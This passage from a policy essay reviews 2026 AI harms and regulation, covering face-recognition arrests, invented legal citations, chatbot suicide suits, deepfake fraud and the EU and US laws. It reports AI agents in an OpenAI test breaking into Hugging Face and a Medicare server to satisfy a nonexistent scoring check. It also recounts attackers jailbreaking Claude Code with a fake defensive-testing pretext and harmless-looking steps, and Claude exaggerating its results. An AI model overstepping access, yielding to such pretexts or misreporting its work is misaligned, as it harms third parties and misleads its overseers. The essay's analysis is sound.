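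These decisions were costly for OpenAI, since a delayed model earns nothing and gives competitors time to catch up. They are good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but they don't show that it has solved it. In mid-November, Inc. Russia described the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as uncertain, although ARC Prize has published scores for GPT-6.2.

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, study its experimental models, training data and monitoring. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. In early December, California's lawsuit was unresolved, and Australia was planning a 2027 law that would require companies to report such incidents.

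### Harm that nobody intended

These agents reached systems they were not supposed to reach, which Sublime had thought impossible for a neural network. However, he was right that AI would do harm before anyone agreed it was AGI. The agents had the skill to break into a technology company, but their reason for doing it was foolish, because it was a scoring check that did not exist. They also sometimes got in each other's way, and some crashed their own machines while experimenting.

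The cases fit less well into Sublime's list of dangers (faults, uses and weak regulation). Nobody misused the agents, because nobody wanted them to attack Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Weak regulation may help explain why companies could wait weeks to report a breach, but not why an agent researching medical spending broke into a government server.

The systems' own faults remain, but those Sublime describes, such as invented references, come from a lack of ability and should become rarer as models improve. Breaking into another company takes ability, so a better model with the same harmful tendencies could do more damage. If we stretched the word "fault" to include pursuing a goal by means that nobody wanted, Sublime's list would include much of what people who worry about AGI have warned about, and his contrast between the two dangers would largely disappear.

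The agents were trying to pass a test. The investigations found no sign that they were trying to survive or to gain power for its own sake, so the cases do not confirm every fear about AGI. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail the test, because the results would help other agents.

OpenAI staff saw the first signs of misbehaviour in an internal model in May, but they withdrew it only after it had broken into another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment. OpenAI had never intended to release the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will notice and withdraw a misbehaving system long before they trust it with anything important, but this model broke in without anyone having trusted it with access to Hugging Face.

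## Harm from deployment and from misuse

Most of the dangers that Sublime lists come from people using AI systems, not from systems that go beyond their instructions. He worries about unreliable answers, confusion over who is legally responsible for them, copied text and pictures, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), job losses, military use, and a society that stops practising basic skills.

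The list mixes two kinds of harm. Deployment harm happens when people use a system for its stated purpose but it makes errors, doesn't suit the task, or is relied on too much, as when a hospital program misses a tumour. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, as when a scammer clones a stranger's voice. The remedies differ, because a better model will probably miss fewer tumours but will also produce a more convincing voice.

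Copyright disputes don't fit well under either deployment or misuse. Sublime feared that models would reproduce parts of protected works in their answers. But Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries to build its models. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

Military use is also hard to classify, because a targeting system is supposed to help kill people. If it picks the wrong building, that is deployment harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The entry presents both the system's use of AI and its role in the strike as uncertain.

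### How an error becomes an injury

An error is most likely to harm someone when the output looks right, the recipient can't or doesn't check it, and the system repeats the process many times. LLMs easily produce errors that look right because developers have trained and tested them in ways that reward confident guesses.

Suppose a government office uses a model to decide a million applications for sickness benefit, and the model gets 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrong. If staff review every decision and catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, 2,000 people still get the wrong result. Now suppose a better model gets only 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, wrong. The reviewers see 999 correct decisions for every wrong one, so they pay less attention and catch only 20 per cent of the mistakes, which leaves 800 people with the wrong result. The better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the number of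 people who get the wrong result falls by only 60 per cent.

Two hundred human clerks who each decide 5,000 cases a year would also make 10,000 mistakes at the same error rate. But their mistakes would differ from clerk to clerk, whereas a model might refuse everyone with the same rare illness. The model's errors are easier to find once somebody looks for a pattern, but much worse for the people who fit it.

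These harms don't require a neural network. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to look for people who had received too much welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was claiming. The government demanded money back from people like her and left them to prove the calculation wrong. According to the 2021 Federal Court judgment approving a settlement, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Robodebt is good evidence that large-scale automation can be dangerous, though not that deep neural networks in particular are.

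### Wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs. At its peak, Florida's FACES system gave more than 260 agencies access to tens of millions of mug shots and driving-licence photos, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. If such software mistook an innocent person for the suspect only once in a million comparisons, a search of 20 million people would still produce about 20 false matches and at most one correct one. A match can help police decide whom to investigate, but it is far too weak to justify an arrest.

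FACES included Robert Dillon in a list of possible matches for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been there. His lawyers allege that the investigating officer treated the match as nearly certain and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. Police arrested him at home, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

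Police officers sometimes trust a facial recognition match over better evidence. In 2023, facial recognition software at a Reno casino identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger showed a police officer several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected a conspiracy involving the Department of Motor Vehicles and arrested him. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

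Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police in Fargo used a facial recognition match to get a warrant, while police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to the account of her lawsuit in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If this account is right, both police forces received the same false match, and Lipps was harmed because one of them acted on it.

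The number of known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States is small but rising. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* describes at least eight, and by September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16. The true number is probably higher, because police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, according to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Kimberlee Williams lost her job because of her wrongful arrest and is still trying to recover five years later, according to the ACLU of Georgia.

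Most of the people wrongly arrested after false face recognition matches have been Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that government tests have found bias in most face recognition algorithms, although the best now show very little difference between groups. Better algorithms should reduce false matches, but a search of millions of faces will still produce some.

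Courts have started to address how police act on AI output. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge let a wrongly arrested man sue the detective personally. The detective's department already had a policy against treating a face recognition match as an identification, but the policy evidently did not prevent the arrest.

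### Invented court cases

In June 2023 a New York judge dealt with a lawyer whose ChatGPT-assisted filing in Mata v. Avianca cited decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records ten fabrications in that case. Charlotin has collected similar cases ever since, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives his total as 712 in December 2025. The legal-software vendor Vaquill reports that the total was 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American cases.

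Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. His total therefore excludes fakes that nobody noticed. It could rise even as models become more accurate, if more people use them or judges get better at spotting fakes.

All three conditions for injury appear in these cases. Legal citations follow a standard format, so a fake looks like a real one. Charlotin says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that the only way to know whether a case exists is to look it up. People who represent themselves may not know how to do this, and they account for 60 per cent of the American cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Lawyers should know how, but when a clerk found fabricated quotations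 in one Louisiana lawyer's draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or distorted quotations and fined him $1,000.

An analysis described by Legal Reader found that, of 3,609 errors, 53 per cent were cases that did not exist, 26 per cent were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. A search in a legal database exposes an invented case in seconds. Misleading descriptions are more likely to go unnoticed, because someone has to read the judgment to discover that a real case does not support the argument.

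Connecting a model to a database of real cases does not stop it from hallucinating. Specialised legal research tools that do this still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of test questions in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These were older tools, and the rates don't measure errors in filings that lawyers had checked.

Some judges now make such errors themselves, though they are supposed to catch them. In October 2026 an appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose clerk had used AI to draft an order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law at issue and attributed statements to fictitious people. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on invented authorities. An invented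 case can do more harm in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief, where it wastes time, because the order can decide what someone is allowed to do.

### The suicidal user

Cases where a chatbot seems to encourage self-harm are hard to classify as either deployment harm or misuse. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI blames Raine's own "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company's definition of misuse also covers "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use, which is much broader than deliberate use of a system to cause harm.

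ChatGPT's stated purpose is to talk about almost anything, and some of its users will be in despair. If its replies deepen that despair, this is deployment harm, because the product is unsuitable for people who were bound to use it. If someone who has already decided to die asks it for help doing so, this is misuse, because that person is deliberately using it to cause harm. A long series of conversations may begin as deployment harm and end as misuse. The developer can foresee and design for both, even though it intends neither, just as engineers put barriers on high bridges to prevent suicide.

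Violence against others can also involve either misuse or deployment harm. If a gunman used ChatGPT to plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as a victim's widow alleges, he misused it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The killing was deliberate, but he had not gone to the chatbot for help with a murder, so if the claims are true, the conversations did deployment harm.

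By early 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court had combined twelve such lawsuits against OpenAI. Of the eight in the plaintiffs' original motion, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Three more suits followed in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). Many of the plaintiffs blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. They claim that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o despite internal warnings about this tendency (Castanet, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*).

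Eight American states filed their own suits on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and coaches users to harm themselves or others (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the suits do not amount to eight separate investigations. OpenAI replied that it had added protections for younger users and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*).

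None of these suits had established that ChatGPT caused a death. So many people use it that some would die by suicide in any given week whatever it said to them. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users is 1.2 million people a week. If the model responded badly to 1 per cent of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

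Sublime asked whether responsibility for a system's failure should fall on its designers, the people who chose its data, the scientists who assessed it, or the company or person using it. The San Francisco cases may provide part of an answer. Product liability law covers products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. In a similar case against Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned its design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that appeal courts will have to settle the matter.

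### Skills and jobs

Sublime fears that people will lose basic skills once machines do the work, leaving too few experts to advance knowledge. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared the clinics' examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent).

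Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less attentive without it. A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and chance alone would rarely produce it. But nobody assigned patients at random, so something else may have changed. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also lower than before its introduction. If the AI helps, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to tell whether doctors lost a skill or only a habit. The study supports Sublime's concern about individual skills, but it is little evidence that science will stagnate.

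He was more definite about jobs, writing that LLMs would "most likely" destroy many assistant, creative and call-centre jobs "in the coming few months", though he added that they might turn out to be helpers instead of cheap replacements. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested such claims in Denmark with surveys and official records for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2 per cent. Many of the workers used chatbots, and their employers often encouraged it.

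The 2026 evidence is less reassuring for young workers. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had put the gap at 13 per cent, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company.

This doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19 per cent of those jobs, because companies may have hired fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and the comparison group may have grown. Software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for such changes by comparing workers within the same firm. Sublime was clearly wrong about the timing, but he may have been right that assistants' work is vulnerable. If companies keep hiring fewer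 beginners, they will train fewer experts, which could erode skills even if experienced workers stayed as good as before.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

In March 2023 Marcus quoted a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that LLMs would help criminals produce more convincing fraudulent messages, faster and in much larger numbers. Criminals now also use fake voices and videos. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes, including one of the chief financial officer.

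Most known cases are smaller and simpler. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 includes a pensioner in Ontario who lost money in a nearly $1 million cryptocurrency fraud that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, and a father in Somerset who lost £140,000 after seeing a fake video of Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist. In Florida, scammers sent the owners of a missing puppy an AI-generated picture of it and asked them to pay a vet's bill. Image generators are not AGI, so these cases strongly support Sublime's claim that limited systems can do harm. They don't show how much more fraud AI causes, because some of the criminals would have tried another trick without it.

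AI makes a larger difference to sexual deepfakes. Making a realistic fake nude of a classmate once took considerable skill at photo editing, but a pupil can now do it with just an app. The same list includes students in Tasmania who reportedly made pornographic images of girls at their school, and an American whom prosecutors accuse of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. These pictures do harm even if everyone knows they are fake, so tools that detect fakes are only a partial remedy.

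### Espionage, persuasion and biology

Skilled attackers use AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company and divided the work into steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions.

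If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the same staff can run ten times as many attacks, even if each is no better than before. But Claude's reports to the attackers also exaggerated its results. They sometimes listed passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check them. Security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for anyone to confirm its account. The company had an interest in making its model look powerful, but also an obvious reason not to admit that spies had used it.

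The UK's AI Security Institute measures the same ability under controlled conditions. One of its tests is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, and all 32 in three of them. No earlier model had completed all 32. The network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies best to poorly defended organisations. Since then, agents have broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to.

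Persuasion is easier to study safely, because researchers can test it on volunteers. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though they could answer that giving to charity is not against a donor's interests. Volunteers have also agreed to listen, unlike most targets of a propaganda campaign. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so someone who wanted only to persuade would have little reason to avoid falsehoods.

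The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Apart from the risk from protein-design tools, some people worry that chatbots could teach beginners to do dangerous laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned the novices to use either LLMs and the internet or the internet alone. In the LLM group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

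These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The LLM group did better at four of the five tasks, and when the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't show what newer models would do, or how much they would help someone who already had laboratory training.

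### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which AI, in Our World in Data's words, "caused or nearly caused harm". Each event gets one number, however many articles describe it. The Kentucky arrest is number 1,816, the highest that can be confirmed for late 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. In September 2026 it showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, while another OECD total from the same month was about 17,048.

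The OECD's total is almost ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, meaning events that might lead to harm. Its entries for that September include a warning about AI from China's minister of state security and a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation, neither of which had injured anybody.

A rise in either total may also reflect a change in how people collect incidents. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. Atherton says many of the new entries concern Kosovo because reports about its election led him to search local news there for earlier cases. He warns against treating the size of such groups of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs.

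TechRound (2026) reports that 179 of the database's 346 incidents for 2025 involved deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses an LLM to classify the database's entries, found that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents that people caused intentionally rose every year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. We would expect this if better models make fewer mistakes and are more useful to criminals. But the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness can fall even as their number rises. If there were 40 such incidents out of 100 in one year and 60 out of 200 in another, their share would fall from 40 to 30 per cent while their number grew by half. The shares may also be skewed if journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a prime minister than a wrongly refused benefit claim.

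Incident counts are even less useful for comparing present harms with rare catastrophes. They don't measure severity, so the missing puppy and the Iranian primary school each count as one incident. They also include only what has already happened. Suppose an AI catastrophe had a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. It would cause an average of 50,000 deaths a year, but there would be a 95 per cent chance that a database had no record of it after ten years.

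The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show whether the danger is real. If the chance were the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any yearly probability from zero to about 26 per cent. Most of the disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI falls within that range.

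## Regulation and the dispute over priorities

Besides the faults of AI systems and the ways people use them, Sublime blames weak regulation. When he submitted his paper in August 2023, neither the European Union nor the United States had a general law on AI. The EU has since adopted one, and several American states have passed narrower laws.

Regulation can be weak in four ways: the law may impose no duty, nobody may enforce the duty, the authorities may lack the information they need to enforce it, or lawmakers may have postponed it. The law in early December 2026 had examples of all four.

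### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, policing, deciding who gets public benefits and keeping products such as lifts safe. Providers of high-risk systems must assess risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

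Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late technical standards, countries' delays in setting up supervisory authorities, and higher than expected compliance costs. These are reasonable grounds, since a company can't easily meet a standard that nobody has written. But in the meantime, people wrongly rejected by a hiring program go without the protection.

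For some systems, the delay will also last beyond the new dates. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A company could start selling a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities do have to comply, but not until August 2030.

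The act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots. Since August 2025 developers have had to document new models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

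The 2026 regulation also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises, examine records and demand explanations. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

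The same regulation added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system to produce such material, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system to produce it. The bans respond directly to the sexual deepfakes that pupils have made of their classmates.

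### American law

The United States still has no general federal law on AI. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing such models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules.

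On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Binding rules come from the states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with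 a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

From 2028, large developers will have to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. The plan must cover models the company uses only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

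McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely aligned with those of California and New York, apart from the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the deadlines for reporting what the laws call critical safety incidents:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
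| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The penalties in Illinois are small. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. A company with $500 million of annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

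The federal government may also override these laws. A White House proposal would replace state AI laws with a federal standard, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026. Before signing the Illinois bill, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation themselves but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

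### Regulating uses or regulating models

Some AI laws regulate uses, setting rules for people who build or run AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring. Others regulate models, setting rules for the developer regardless of what customers do with the model. The EU does both, while the three state laws regulate models.

The best case for regulating uses is that harm depends on the setting. The same LLM can summarise a novel or help decide who gets sickness benefit, and its developer may not know how it is being used. The benefits office does know, and it can check whether the system keeps refusing people with a particular illness. Rules on uses also stay relevant when technology changes, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm whether a large or small model produced it.

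A threshold based on computing power can go out of date quickly. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, in a little over two years developers will need only 10²⁵ calculations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The Illinois law would apply to today's model but not to the later one. Legislators can lower the threshold, but then it will cover more small developers.

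The best case for regulating models is that a handful of companies make the models that thousands of others build on. Only the developer can change how a model is trained, and a clinic with two doctors can't test it for hidden faults. If 10,000 customers each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $200 million, mostly on finding the same problems. Criminals won't obey rules on use, but a developer that regulators can locate and fine will usually obey rules on models. A model can also do harm during training, before anyone uses it.

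A law can regulate both AI providers and the people who use their systems. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes, for example, requires providers to add safeguards and punishes people who use the systems to create such pictures. The choice between the two approaches matters most when a government has money or political support for only one.

### An unfair refusal, a false voice and a break-in

Suppose a government office uses an LLM to decide claims for sickness benefit, and the system wrongly refuses people with a rare illness. A law that regulates uses of AI suits this case well. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk, so the provider would have to test the system's accuracy and the office would have to assign trained people to oversee it. These duties start in December 2027 for new systems, but may not start until August 2030 for systems already in use. Until then, claimants depend on older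 law, such as the EU's data protection rules, which restrict important decisions made by a computer alone.

The state laws on models would not protect these claimants, even if the office wrongly refused thousands of them, because a wrongful refusal is not one of the three kinds of conduct that count towards catastrophic risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme would also have fallen outside the AI Act if the scheme had run in Europe, because the act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and Robodebt used simple arithmetic. A law on automated decisions in general would close this gap.

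Suppose a scammer clones a woman's voice from a video she posted online, phones her father and asks for bail money. Fraud is already a crime everywhere, so banning this use of voice cloning would add little. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent, but a scammer willing to steal will ignore that rule too. Police may be unable to find him, or he may live in a country that won't extradite him.

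The EU requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. Systems released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The mark helps websites that check uploaded recordings, but the father hears only a voice on the phone, and his phone may not check for the mark. The scammer can also use free software that doesn't add one. The state laws on models don't help either, because cloning a voice takes a far smaller model than those laws cover.

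A better rule might follow the intimate deepfake ban and require voice-cloning services to take reasonable steps to check that the speaker consents, for example by asking for a live recording of a random sentence. Banks could delay large transfers to new accounts. Neither measure would stop every scam, but both would apply to businesses that the authorities can find.

In the third case, an agent in training breaks into an outside company, as happened to Hugging Face. Rules on how AI is used do little here because nobody chose a harmful use. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, had only been asked to research medical spending. Laws against hacking also fit poorly because they generally require that a person intended or knew about the intrusion.

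Laws on models apply more naturally, but the reporting duty in Illinois has a gap. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage would have to be reported only under the deception clause, if at all. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, though it is one of the clearest cases of agents acting without authorisation.

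A short reporting deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach on 10 September. Counted from 12 August, when the company already knew of the breach, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. But nobody was injured, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. Even when an incident is reportable, the Illinois law requires the developer to notify the authorities, but not the organisation its agent broke into. The law also exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests, though the state will publish anonymised totals.

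The EU imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear whether those duties would have applied. A simple rule would close much of the gap. Any developer that learns its agent has entered someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner and a regulator within a few days.

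A person's view on AGI doesn't settle the choice between these approaches. The agents of 2026 broke into real companies, which is a reason to regulate training even if neural networks never reach AGI. There is also reason to regulate the use of AI in benefits decisions even if AGI arrives in five years, because laws on frontier models don't cover those decisions.

The view matters more for deciding how strict the rules should be and when they should apply. A government might require developers to get permission before every large training run. If the next model could escape human control, waiting for proof of harm would be reckless, and the requirement could be worth a long delay. If networks are close to their limit, the requirement would delay useful products for little benefit. Requiring developers to report break-ins would burden them so little that it makes sense in both cases.

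### Whether talk of AGI is a distraction

Some critics object to giving AGI so much attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about the risks of LLMs, replied a few days later that it was dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also demanded that people always be able to tell when they encounter synthetic media, which the EU's marking rule now partly meets.

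That June the journal *Nature* made the same complaint in an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of AI destroying humanity helps technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI already does.

Warnings that AI might end the world could help AI companies in several ways. They make the product sound powerful, which could attract investors. Rules against remote dangers cost companies less today than rules about bias or copyright, and expensive licences could keep smaller competitors out. Critics had some grounds for suspicion in 2023. In May Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and in June *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

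But a company can benefit from an idea without having caused it to spread. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the investment boom, that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. It adds that even if talk of existential risk did increase investment, it wouldn't necessarily draw attention away from present harms. Companies also have no common interest in frightening people, as Huang's complaints about predictions of doom show. And in 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill aimed specifically at catastrophic harm, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI's opposition looks more like ordinary reluctance to accept any binding rules than a plan to shift attention from present harms to catastrophic ones.

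Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. If such talk is a distraction, people who had just read about catastrophe should have worried less about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

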